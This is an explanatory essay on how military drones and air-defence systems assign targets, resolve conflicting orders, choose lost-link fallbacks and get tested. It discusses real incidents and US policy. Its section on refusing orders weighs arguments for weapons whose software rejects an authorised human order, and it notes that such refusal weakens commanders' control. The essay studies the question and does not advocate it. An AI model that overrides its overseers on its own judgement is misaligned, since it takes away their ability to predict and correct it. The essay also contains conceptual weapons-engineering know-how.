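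Now suppose jamming cuts the link before the drones share any bids. Both choose target 1, their highest score, and nobody takes target 2. If a second attack on target 1 adds nothing, the total falls to 9. (Sometimes it does add something. Air-defence crews may deliberately fire two interceptors at one missile in case the first misses, so the software has to know whether a duplicate is intended.)

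*Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (2026) offers a way to measure this error by dividing the sum of the drones' bids by the value the team achieves. The ratio is 1 when the drones have full information. When the link is cut, the bids add up to 17 and the team achieves 9, so the ratio is about 1.9. Both drones follow their instruction to take one target each, but the team loses value because each drone overvalues its own choice when it has no information about the other's. The paper's inequalities imply a guaranteed share of 1/(1 + ratio), which falls from a half to about 35 percent in this case.

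### When only some messages arrive

Lott and Honary simulated four robots that had to divide ten targets among themselves over a network that could lose messages. The robots stayed still and negotiated for up to 500 rounds. When every message arrived, a version of the bundle algorithm designed for irregular communication reached a stable division in 98 of 100 trials. When the simulation dropped half the messages at random, the robots reached a complete division without conflicts in 35 trials, and the division remained stable in only nine of those.

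Two of the other methods succeeded in all 100 trials at the same loss rate. In one of them, each robot runs the same Hungarian calculation on the same data, so the robots don't need to exchange bids. But the test gave every robot the same list of target coordinates and starting positions, and military drones under jamming may well not have the same data.

The robots also had to update their information once they started moving. A robot crossed a target off its list only when it arrived there itself or received a report that another robot was there. If the report was lost, the robot went to the target anyway. When the aim was to keep the longest route short, the two methods that had worked perfectly in negotiation averaged about 1.4 and 1.7 duplicate visits per mission across the degraded networks.

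These results probably understate the difficulty for weapons. The targets did not move or fight back, and the simulation never dropped collision warnings as it did other messages. A robot that made a wasted trip could usually carry on to the next target, but an air-defence crew may have only seconds before a missile that no system has claimed hits.

### Coordination in air defence

Air-defence units also have to work out whether an aircraft is friendly. They work from tracks, which are running estimates of an object's position, speed and identity. Software builds each track from repeated radar detections and shares it over a network, so a battery can follow aircraft that its own radar cannot detect.

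A unit identifies friendly aircraft by sending a coded radio query, which their transponders should answer with the right code. A valid answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code, or the aircraft may be civilian. Crews therefore also consider its route, speed and behaviour.

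Engagement authority is the right to order or permit an engagement. A headquarters that keeps this authority must approve each target. If it delegates it, batteries can fire within set rules while headquarters watches for two batteries engaging the same target and for attacks on friendly aircraft. Delegation saves time, but headquarters must then notice a mistake and send an override before the missile arrives.

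Commanders also set a weapons-control state, which tells units how certain they must be before firing. US and NATO forces use three:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

The difference between weapons tight and weapons free matters most for an unidentified track, which a unit may fire on under weapons free but must leave alone under weapons tight. A weapons-control state is therefore a priority rule that commanders can change by radio, and a battery that misses the message will keep applying the old rule.

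Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, can automate most of an engagement, from detecting and tracking a target to guiding the missile. Crews choose how much to delegate. They can activate stored criteria, such as a tracked object's speed, height and heading. When an object meets the criteria, the system recommends engaging it or, in its most automatic setting, fires unless a sailor stops it.

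The evidence on Aegis is much stronger for interception than for choosing between commands. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, reports that a version built to defend Guam has shown an initial ability to detect, track and intercept a medium-range ballistic missile. It also reports a simulated Aegis engagement of a manoeuvring hypersonic missile. Neither result measures how well the system handles two ships claiming the same target, or a human order that contradicts its stored criteria.

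The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects equipment that used to work in separate batteries. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, its network joins Sentinel and Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and the operations centres where soldiers monitor and direct engagements. The software can combine data from several radars and share it across the network, while soldiers still decide whether to fire.

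Northrop Grumman, which makes IBCS, claims 32 successes in 32 flight tests since 2015, according to ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025). In October 2025, soldiers used the system to intercept two manoeuvring cruise missiles, according to the Army account summarised in Sherman's *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* (2025). These are real interceptions, but a count of successful flights doesn't measure how the system performs when dozens of tracks overlap and messages arrive late.

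DOT&E's judgement is harder to use because its main test report, from March 2023, is classified. In its public summary, written before the October 2025 flight, DOT&E reported that testers had found deficiencies and that the Army still had to demonstrate the corrections. It expected the Army's 2026 test campaign to be the first chance to put several new radars and launchers on one IBCS network, which is closer to the conditions in which assignment errors are likely.

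### How two correct decisions make a wrong one

Each battery's decision depends on the accuracy of the tracks it receives. Suppose two radars detect the same jet, flying at 250 metres per second, and software treats reports within 500 metres of each other as one object. If one radar's report arrives four seconds late and the software doesn't correct for the delay, the report places the jet a kilometre behind its true position, and the network shows two tracks. Good software uses time stamps to estimate the jet's current position from old reports, but a wrong clock or a sharp turn can still make one jet appear as two.

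The northern battery fires at the first track and reports this correctly. The southern battery sees a second hostile track that nobody has engaged, and it fires too. Each crew has followed its rules, but both tracks are the same jet, so they have fired two missiles at one target. The bundle algorithm wouldn't catch the error, because it only detects a conflict when two bids are for the same target.

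If the jet is friendly, the duplicate is more dangerous. Its transponder reply may be attached to the first track, leaving the second unidentified. Under weapons free, the southern battery may fire at the second track and hit an aircraft that the network has already identified as friendly. Weapons tight would prevent this unless something else made the second track look hostile. (The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the USS Gettysburg's in 2024 are reminders that air defences do destroy friendly aircraft.)

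The opposite error leaves a target unengaged. If two attackers fly 300 metres apart, the same software may merge them into one track. One battery engages that track, the other correctly holds its fire, and the second attacker gets through.

Late messages can have the same effect even when every track is accurate. Suppose two batteries, North and South, follow the rule "give way if another unit has claimed the target", and messages take two seconds to arrive. North claims a missile, and South claims it half a second later, before North's message arrives. South then receives North's claim and gives way. Half a second later, North receives South's claim and also gives way, so neither battery fires.

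A fixed tie-break, such as letting the lower-numbered battery keep the target, prevents this failure. The auction methods that Lott and Honary tested included tie-breaks. In the simplest method, a message releasing a target could clear only the matching out-of-date claim, not a stronger claim from another robot. But a tie-break works only if the units eventually receive each other's claims and use the same label for the target.

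Developers of track-fusion software try to fix the labels by combining data from several drones into one picture. Brad Petersen of the Space Dynamics Laboratory described his team's version to an industry panel, and Zoldi reports in *Mission-Centric Autonomy* that it was validated on real platforms in North Dakota. The article gives no error rates, so the validation is better treated as a developer's claim. Petersen's team also works on "dark swarms" that limit their radio emissions to avoid detection, but a drone that stays silent can't signal to the others which target it has taken.

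### Turning a commander's intent into tasks

Assignment software needs a list of targets and a way of scoring them before it can assign any. Newer systems derive both from a commander's stated intent, such as "protect the bridge". Suppose the software adds five points to target 2 because it is closer to the bridge. Drone A's scores become 9 for target 1 and 12 for target 2, and drone B's become 8 for each. The auction now sends A to target 2 and B to target 1, the reverse of the earlier result. If the commander meant a different bridge, the auction would still run correctly, but it would assign the drones using the wrong priorities.

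Anduril's Lattice and Shield AI's Hivemind both turn an operator's intent into actions for uncrewed aircraft. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) describes them as proposing actions while a human authorises lethal force. The article largely follows the makers' descriptions, although it warns against assuming consistent compliance with the law. Its strongest evidence is a flight in February 2026, when an Anduril YFQ-44A switched between the two packages in the air and completed identical mission points under each. The flight is good evidence that one aircraft can accept software from two suppliers, but it provides little evidence on whether both packages would turn an ambiguous order into the same tasks.

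The Pentagon wants one operator to direct a mixed fleet in this way. It launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge in January 2026 and announced progress in November. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the results will be published only when the challenge ends, so for now the announcement is evidence only of what the software is designed to do. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* noted in February that military swarming remained largely unproven in combat. It added that drone light shows are poor evidence for swarming because the drones follow pre-programmed routes under central control.

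In what appears to be the same contest, language models were entered as translators. Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) said that OpenAI's model would only convert spoken orders into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. A diagram in one bid placed the software inside the "Orchestrator", between the operator and the machines. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, defence officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translation, though later phases of the contest include finding and engaging targets.

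Researchers disagree about how much a language model should do. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), the model interprets the operator's intention, breaks it into tasks and plans the mission. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) uses a small model only to turn speech into a structured order. Conventional planning algorithms, which give the same output for the same input, then allocate the tasks.

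The narrower design has better support so far. Iannoli (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, found that general-purpose language models struggled to carry out even simple swarm tasks reliably unless other software connected them to the drones' actual state and supported execution. Majeed and Majid (2026), in *CommandSwarm*, describe a system that filters commands for safety before they reach the model, then rejects any plan containing an action not on an approved list. They tested eleven models and concluded that compact ones can produce useful plans within such a system.

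A list of approved actions can block an invented action, but it can't show that a permitted action is the one the commander wanted. *SkySim* (2026) has a similar limit. Its drones hold their last commanded position if the language model takes too long or returns a badly formed answer, but a well-formed answer based on a misunderstanding would pass that check.

Misunderstanding the word "cover", for example, could create a conflict with a standing order. In US air defence, a unit ordered to cover a target must track it and be ready to fire, but not fire yet. In ordinary speech, "cover the convoy" is a request for protection, which might include shooting. A commander might say this while the weapons-control state is tight, a standing order that forbids attacks on unidentified vehicles. If the software then creates a task to attack any vehicle that approaches the convoy, the task conflicts with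 that order but is more recent and appears to come from the same commander.

If the priority rule is "the latest human order wins", the software's interpretation overrides an order that the commander never meant to change. The language model may not detect the conflict if its designers did not include the standing order in its input. The structured order can also lose a condition. If its format has no field for "until the convoy has passed", the task may continue after the convoy has passed.

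Designers could reduce this risk by labelling each task as stated by the commander or inferred by software. An inferred task would rank below every standing order, and only an explicit command from someone authorised to give it could change the weapons-control state. This would delay intended rule changes, because the commander would have to order them separately, and a drone that had already lost its link wouldn't receive them.

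## Defining the safe fallback

A drone needs a fallback action for when it loses its link or its priority rules do not settle a conflict between two orders. Designers choose that action before the flight, when they cannot know where the drone will be or who will be underneath it. They have seven main options, each dangerous in some circumstances.

| Fallback | Why designers choose it | When it is dangerous |
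|---|---|---|
| Continue | Jamming cannot stop the mission | A ceasefire has begun, and the recall order cannot reach the drone |
| Hold position | The link may return | The drone circles over a town until its fuel runs out |
| Return | The military keeps the aircraft | Friendly batteries expect an attack from that direction |
| Land | The flight ends under control | The only flat ground nearby is a busy road |
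| Self-destruct | The enemy cannot capture the drone | The wreckage would fall on people |
| Withhold fire | Nobody dies from a mistaken shot | The unidentified object is a missile heading for a crowded ship |
| Ask a human | A person may have information that the sensors missed | The missile will arrive before the answer |

Designers usually combine several options, so that a drone holds first, then returns, then lands. A system that asks a human always needs another option in case nobody answers. If nobody does, a weapon with a human in the loop, who must approve each strike, does not fire, while one with a human on the loop, who only monitors and can intervene, does. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting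 Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the move envisaged in the doctrine happened, weapons would fire when nobody answered, instead of holding fire.

Self-destruction is mainly a defence against capture. Crews can wipe the data on a Reaper or a Predator (an older, smaller drone) by remote command, but the wipe may fail if the link is down, as Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009) pointed out. In 2016, a crew lost control of a Reaper over northern Syria and it crashed. Coalition aircraft destroyed it to keep it out of enemy hands, according to the Air Force statement in *Air Force MQ-9 Reaper Drone Crashed in Syria* (2016). An explosive charge on a timer would need neither a link nor a second aircraft, but it could destroy a drone that was about to reconnect.

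Operators can trigger self-destruction by accident too. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot relayed a finding by the Pentagon's test office that a headset wire pressed an operator's spacebar and started the self-destruct mechanism of a Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter. The blog doubted that a single button could start any such mechanism, so the story is weak evidence about the design.

### Lost-link procedures

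Details differ between military drones, but a typical lost-link procedure runs like this:

1. A timer runs out because the aircraft has received no valid message for a set period.
2. The aircraft keeps to its route or circles while both ends try to reconnect.
3. If the link stays down, the autopilot switches to a stored route, often climbing first to clear high ground and improve reception.
4. The aircraft flies to a waiting point or a recovery site, where another crew may be able to take control over a shorter-range radio.
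5. If no crew makes contact, the aircraft lands by itself or ends its flight at a place that planners chose in advance.

Designers have to compromise on the timer's length, because a short timer can let a brief interruption end a mission and a long one lets the aircraft fly far without control. At 300 km/h, a drone covers five kilometres in a minute.

The stored route also goes out of date. Popular Science reported that Predator pilots constantly update the pattern the aircraft will fly if the link drops. If they forget, the drone may follow a route that made sense an hour earlier, when it was on the other side of a mountain. Like any old order, a lost-link procedure can therefore conflict with new circumstances.

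A link can also fail in one direction only. On 13 May 2009, a Predator supporting operations in Afghanistan lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground. It never returned to base, and nobody found a crash site. The US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) gives no cause, though investigators ruled out weather, fuel starvation, maintenance and the crew's performance. The summary does not mention whether the aircraft could still receive commands. If it could, a timer that checks only for incoming messages would not have triggered the lost-link procedure, even though the crew could no longer see what the aircraft was doing.

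Open-source autopilots have similar procedures. PX4, which flies many small drones, has separate emergency rules for problems such as losing contact with the pilot's hand controller, losing contact with the ground station, or running low on battery. When one of these rules triggers, the drone usually holds its position for a few seconds so that a person can notice and take over. It then takes the action its owner selected for that failure. If that action is to return, the drone normally climbs to a set height, flies home and lands.

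When two of PX4's emergency rules trigger together, the software picks the more severe action from a fixed list. In order of increasing severity, the list includes holding, returning and landing, with cutting the motors near the end. So if the owner has chosen "return" for a lost controller and "land" for a low battery, the drone lands. If the drone should return but can't work out its position, the software moves down the list to landing, then to a plain descent.

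This rule is easy to read and always produces a result. But "severe" on this list refers to how abruptly the flight ends, which is a poor measure of the harm that follows. A drone over a lake with a few minutes of battery left would be safer heading for the shore than landing at once. And a clear list doesn't guarantee that the software will handle every combination correctly, as the Brixton landing showed.

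### Fire Scout and Reaper

In two American cases, the fallback itself failed. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout at Patuxent River in Maryland when the operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter's program should have brought it back to base, FlightGlobal (2010) reported, but it flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. It went 23 miles (37 km) that way, according to a Navy captain's statement in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). A Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from the city in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operators regained control after switching to another ground control station.

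AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, quoting The New York Times, reports a Navy commander's remark that the drone's automatic return "did not happen as planned". The Navy blamed a "software anomaly", restricted the aircraft's flights and wrote a correction. The Register reports that a user's action also contributed.

By then the MQ-8B fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours, but those hours are weak evidence about the lost-link procedure, which runs only when the link drops. That procedure should have brought the aircraft back, but its operators had to use a second ground station to recover it.

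The Reaper over Afghanistan was more dangerous because it was armed and heading for another country. Its crew lost control of it during a combat mission on 13 September 2009, and a crewed aircraft shot it down over a remote part of the north before it could leave Afghan airspace, according to the US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. It hit a mountainside, and the Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries. The order to shoot came only after every option for regaining control had failed, a spokesman said in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*.

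Accounts of the last minutes differ. Security Management's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* reported that an F-15E fighter fired a Sidewinder missile that made the drone crash into the mountain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), drawing on a New York Times report about leaked Pentagon documents, added that the missile took out the engine as the Reaper neared Tajikistan, and that the controller regained control at the last minute and steered it into the mountainside. If this later version is right, the link came back too late to save the aircraft, and the controller could only choose where it crashed.

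None of these accounts explains why a stored route didn't keep the Reaper inside Afghanistan, and the Air Force spokesman declined to speculate. But the Air Force's decision shows that its commanders considered an armed drone crossing the border worse than losing the drone. A fighter had to stop the Reaper because the drone's own procedure had not.

Popular Science described lost links as a common problem for the Reaper and the Predator, but we can't judge from these cases how often the procedures fail, because safe returns rarely make the news.

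### When to withhold fire

In air defence, withholding fire can kill more people than firing, so it is not always the safer fallback. A short calculation shows when each choice does less harm on average.

Let p be the probability that an approaching object is a real attack. Let F be the harm if the system shoots down something harmless, and M the harm if a real attack gets through. Assume for now that a shot always hits.

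- Firing does harm only if the object is harmless, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × F.
- Withholding fire does harm only if the attack is real, so its expected harm is p × M.

Firing is better when (1 − p) × F < p × M. Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), so the system should fire only if

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose an attack would kill 100 people on a ship, so M = 100. If the object might instead be a light aircraft with two people on board, the threshold is 2/102, or about 2 percent. If it might be an airliner carrying 200, the threshold is 200/300, or about 67 percent. If the chance of an attack is 30 percent, the system should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second.

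The threshold also moves when somebody changes what counts as harm, as these examples show.

| What the designers count | F | M | Threshold | At p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft, everyone counts equally | 2 | 100 | 2% | Fire |
| Airliner, everyone counts equally | 200 | 100 | 67% | Hold |
| Airliner, each passenger counts as a tenth of a sailor | 20 | 100 | 17% | Fire |
| Airliner, only the ship's crew counts | 0 | 100 | 0% | Fire |
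| Airliner, and a second defence would halve the ship's losses | 200 | 50 | 80% | Hold |

A programmer could unintentionally make the software value a passenger's life at a tenth of a sailor's, for example by giving a lost ship a very large penalty and a mistaken shot a modest one, though probably nobody would write that ratio in a requirement. Each version of the software would then choose the option that its own penalties rank as "safest". NASA's order of people, property and mission doesn't determine which option is safest, because people are at risk either way.

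Weapons-control states set a similar threshold in words rather than numbers. A commander who moves a battery from weapons tight to weapons free in effect lowers the threshold.

The assumption that a shot always hits doesn't affect the threshold if a shot is equally likely to hit an airliner or an attacking missile, because the chance cancels out. But an airliner is big and slow, which makes it easier to hit. If the interceptor would hit an airliner 90 percent of the time and the missile only half the time, the threshold rises from 67 percent to about 78 percent.

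Estimating p is harder than setting the threshold. Suppose a classifier (software that sorts objects into types) flags 95 percent of real attacks and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless aircraft. If only one object in 100 is an attack, then among 10,000 objects it flags 95 attacks and 495 harmless aircraft, so a flagged object is an attack only about 16 percent of the time. A designer who took "95 percent accurate" to mean p = 95 percent would have the system fire at the possible airliner, although the correct figure is far below the threshold for doing so.

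The formula also compares firing now only with never firing. If the crew can spare ten seconds for another radar reading or a radio call, waiting may be better than either. Under the Article 57 duty described in Antena 3's *O problemă majoră de etică a războiului din Ucraina*, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, so passing the threshold doesn't make an attack lawful.

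### Refusing an order to protect civilians

Software already rejects some human orders, for example in Watchkeeper's ground computer. The dispute is over whether a weapon should also reject an authorised order to attack because its software predicts too much harm to civilians.

One argument for letting a drone refuse orders is that it may detect something its commander cannot see. If a drone loses its link on the way to attack a truck and its camera then shows an ambulance parked beside the target, only the drone's software can stop the attack. Soldiers also have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, so a drone that carries out every order removes a check that a human crew might have provided. Enemark told the UK Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that supporters of AI control over whole weapon systems generally expect it to produce ethically better results than human control.

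David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has made the best-known recent argument of this kind. In 2014 he chaired a commission that thought programmers could not make autonomous weapons for ground operations comply with the Geneva Conventions. In a June 2026 interview, he called for work towards "a moral component built into future AI-powered weapon systems". Glenton (2026) attacked the interview in *Former spy-chief-turned-arms-firm-adviser says military AI can be moral*.

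In his Engelsberg Ideas essay *Drone warfare with a moral code*, Omand argues that warfare is becoming too fast for a person to approve each shot. The questions that person would ask are already familiar from the laws of war, such as whether the target is legitimate, how reliable the identification is, how many civilians might die, and whether there is time to wait. Omand regards these as trade-offs that commanders can weight in advance. Software would then choose the best action under those weights and store them for later inspection, and the commander who set them would answer for the result.

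Mail.ru's account of a Guardian interview describes six variables that an operator would weight before a mission, and settings such as the expected share of civilians around a target.

In Omand's design, the drone holds fire because the commander's own weights lead to that result, not because a machine should overrule its commander on principle. This makes refusal much easier to reconcile with human control, but it also limits the protection that refusal offers. The weights play the same role as F and M in the firing calculation, and if the commander gives civilian deaths a low weight, the drone will seldom refuse.

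Omand argues that such a system should be possible but gives no test results. Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called the position both pointless and dangerous, and argued that AI only processes data and cannot judge whether someone is a civilian or whether deaths are proportionate. Zee Talat, a specialist in language models at Edinburgh's School of Informatics, objected in the Antena 3 report that such models produce probable answers, and that people do not make moral decisions that way.

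Talat's point applies mainly to designs that put a language model in charge. Cole's objection applies to Omand's design too, because weights are useless if the software miscounts the civilians. Omand partly accepts this when he calls the sea less ethically challenging than a crowded city. (He also advises Paladin Capital, which invests in cybersecurity companies, so he may have a commercial interest, though that doesn't tell us whether he is right.)

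Letting a weapon refuse orders is open to the objection that it weakens human control, even if the software recognises civilians reliably. Commanders need to predict what a weapon will do, and it is harder to plan around one that may reject a valid order. If it wrongly rejects an order to destroy a rocket launcher, the rockets may kill the people the commander was trying to protect. An enemy who learns what makes the weapon refuse can also exploit this, for instance by painting a red cross on the launcher.

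Whoever writes the refusal rule gains some control over the system. If a manufacturer sets the rule and the commander can't change it, some of the commander's control passes to the manufacturer.

Letting the commander override a refusal solves that problem but also lets people disable the safeguard. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI that people would certainly switch off a drone's moral code when they wanted to. He thinks AI would probably follow the laws of war better than people have, and he sees people who break them as the greater problem. The Watchkeeper crew at Boscombe Down similarly disabled their aircraft's automatic aborts.

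One compromise is to let software refuse an order only when refusing means using less force. A weapon could then reject an order to attack, but never an order to stop. This works reasonably well for a strike drone, which can usually abandon an attack without killing anyone, but badly for a battery defending a city, where refusing to fire may let a missile through.

Another compromise is for the system to refuse on grounds that people can check in advance. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey proposes that commanders divide the battlefield into cells, each with a limit on autonomy and an expiry time. Near a hospital, for example, only systems with a high enough certified rating could choose targets by themselves. The drone carries a map of the cells on board. When it crosses a boundary or the time runs out, it drops to its most restrictive mode and stays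 there until someone loads a new permission.

A location is much easier to test than a judgement about proportionality, and the rule keeps working without a radio link. Carey criticises relying on preset programs alone mainly because commanders need a link to change them in flight.

The map has its own weaknesses. Without satellite navigation, a drone whose position estimate drifts by 50 metres a minute could be 500 metres out after ten minutes, which may put it on the wrong side of a boundary. Carey proposes certifying a drone for a cell only if its likely position error is small enough. The map can also be out of date, because civilians move. Still, a fixed limit like this seems the most defensible form of refusal at present, because it doesn't depend on software recognising a civilian and the commander knows before launch where the drone will hold its fire.

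### Fallback duties in US policy

The main US rule on these choices is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If a system can't do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". When a weapon needs senior approval, officials must verify that its design meets this requirement before they allow its development.

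The limit on area was new in 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the earlier edition, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that it had required only a limit on time. He reads the change as a ban on fielding autonomous weapons without limits on both time and geography.

Other clauses add that the department must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operators stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if part of the system has failed.

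These duties leave some cases uncovered. When an engagement goes outside its limits, the directive names two of the seven fallbacks: stop, or ask a human. A drone that has lost its link can't ask. But the clause doesn't require it to stop if it is still within its permitted time and area and the engagement still matches its orders, so continuing may be permissible. The directive also doesn't specify where the aircraft should go afterwards, and it doesn't apply to unarmed drones. Designers have to decide what "terminate" means for a missile already in flight.

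The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and it requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and explicitly excludes reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. US policy therefore does not make withholding fire the automatic answer. Somebody still has to decide what level of unintended engagements is acceptable, much as somebody has to choose F and M.

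Under the 2012 edition, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, it could not select targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 edition dropped this rule, but its definitions keep much of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, so a drone designed to pick its own targets when jammed would have an autonomous mode and fall under the stricter rules for autonomous weapons.

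The wording may change again. A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. That period ended in early September.

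## Testing the ranking and keeping override usable

A drone's terrain and traffic monitors can each pass every test alone, yet the drone may still crash when both send manoeuvre commands at once. Engineers therefore have to test priority rules and fallbacks with several monitors triggering together. They also have to test the human override, because an operator may have too little time to use it or may trust the software too much to try.

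### Counting the combinations

In a design like NASA's EVAA, six separate monitors form 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and all six can trigger in 720 different orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Adding the orders in which only two to five of them trigger brings the total to 1,950.

The order in which the monitors trigger matters because the first manoeuvre changes the aircraft's height, speed and heading before the next one starts. A drone that has just climbed has lost speed, so a sharp turn that was safe a few seconds earlier might now stall it.

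Testing all 15 pairs would still miss some failures. Suppose a drone can leave a valley by climbing, turning left or turning right. The traffic monitor rules out climbing, the border monitor rules out turning left, and a monitor for a hospital's no-fly zone rules out turning right. Any two of these monitors leave one route open, so the software could pass every pair test. When all three trigger, every route is ruled out, and the drone's path depends on a ranking that the pair tests never used.

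Each combination also comes in many versions. With ten heights, ten speeds and ten time gaps between the two triggers, the 15 pairs alone need 15,000 tests.

### What a series of successes can prove

If a system fails with probability p on each run, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000, this falls to 5 percent at 2,995 runs. So about 3,000 failure-free runs support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. (A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of runs.)

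A thousand clean runs would be much weaker evidence, because a system that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of passing them all. If one run fails, the same claim requires about 4,700 runs. If engineers then fix the fault, they have new software, so strictly they should start counting again.

The claim also covers only conditions like those in the test. Suppose two monitors conflict in one run out of 100. Then 3,000 clean runs include only about 30 conflicts, which is enough to show only that the failure rate in conflicts is below about 1 in 10. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of the 15 pairs, engineers would need about 45,000 runs in total. To show it for each of the 720 orders, they would need about 2.2 million. They would still learn little about jamming from these runs if satellite navigation worked throughout.

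Testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that civil aviation demands. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a failure in civil aviation counts as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by flying would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft in the air continuously for more than 340 years.

### Simulation, proof and flight tests

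Simulation makes the large numbers manageable, since a single computer doing one run per second would finish 2.2 million runs in 25 days. But simulated runs include only the problems that programmers thought to put in. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen repeats a warning that engineers can demonstrate almost anything in simulation if the conditions are ideal enough. He compares military drones with self-driving cars, which companies tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona, and argues that drones tested in peacetime are not robust enough for war. That seems too sweeping now that drones in Ukraine routinely finish attacks under automatic guidance, but a simulator built in peacetime may well leave out what an enemy will do.

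A formal proof shows mathematically that a property holds in every case a model allows. If each of six monitors either requests a manoeuvre or does not, there are 64 combinations, and a program can check that the switch sends exactly one command in each. Proofs about a moving aircraft are harder and, as on VISTA, cover only the model. Engineers can allow for some difference between the model and the real aircraft, for example by assuming any wind speed up to 20 metres per second, but the monitor then has to intervene earlier.

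A proof also can't show that the requirement was right. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the correct system. Engineers could prove that a drone always puts staying clear of the border ahead of avoiding the terrain, even if that order is wrong.

Flight tests use real sensors in real air, so engineers usually run them in stages, starting with a pilot on board who can take over. The US Air Force recently began piloted flights and autonomy tests on modified F-16s that AI agents can fly, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026). A pilot makes such tests much safer, but each time the pilot takes over, the testers cannot see how the software would have finished the manoeuvre.

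Testers also avoid the most dangerous conflicts. For example, the VISTA jet's "ground" was an imaginary floor at 18,700 feet. At ten runs a day, 3,000 flight runs would take 300 days, so flights are more useful for checking the simulator's accuracy than for counting successes.

### Auto GCAS

Pilots have come to accept the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a monitor, even though it takes control from them. It entered service on the F-16 in autumn 2014, after more than three decades of research, and contains no machine learning. When it predicts the jet is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

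Pilots may switch off a collision-avoidance monitor that keeps interfering, so its designers had to consider interference as well as collisions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives the order of its requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts the system's main purpose last. If a recovery manoeuvre might endanger the jet, the first requirement favours doing nothing.

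Because of the second requirement, Auto GCAS acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up. It should therefore seldom conflict with an alert pilot who is flying low on purpose, but acting so late leaves less margin for error in the terrain map or the aircraft's position.

Intervening late reduces nuisance activations, which are recoveries triggered when there is no real danger. Nuisance activations can easily outnumber rescues. If one flight in 100,000 would hit the ground without the system, and the system wrongly activates on one in 1,000, pilots will experience 100 nuisance activations for every rescue. In a study that Hobbs and Li cite, one pilot thought a single mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off.

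A pilot can also cancel a recovery from the control stick. The cancel command takes priority over the recovery, which takes priority over ordinary stick movements. This ranking lets a conscious pilot keep the final decision while protecting an unconscious one.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned him, and his instructor radioed "two recover" three times, but he couldn't respond. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at that rate of descent.

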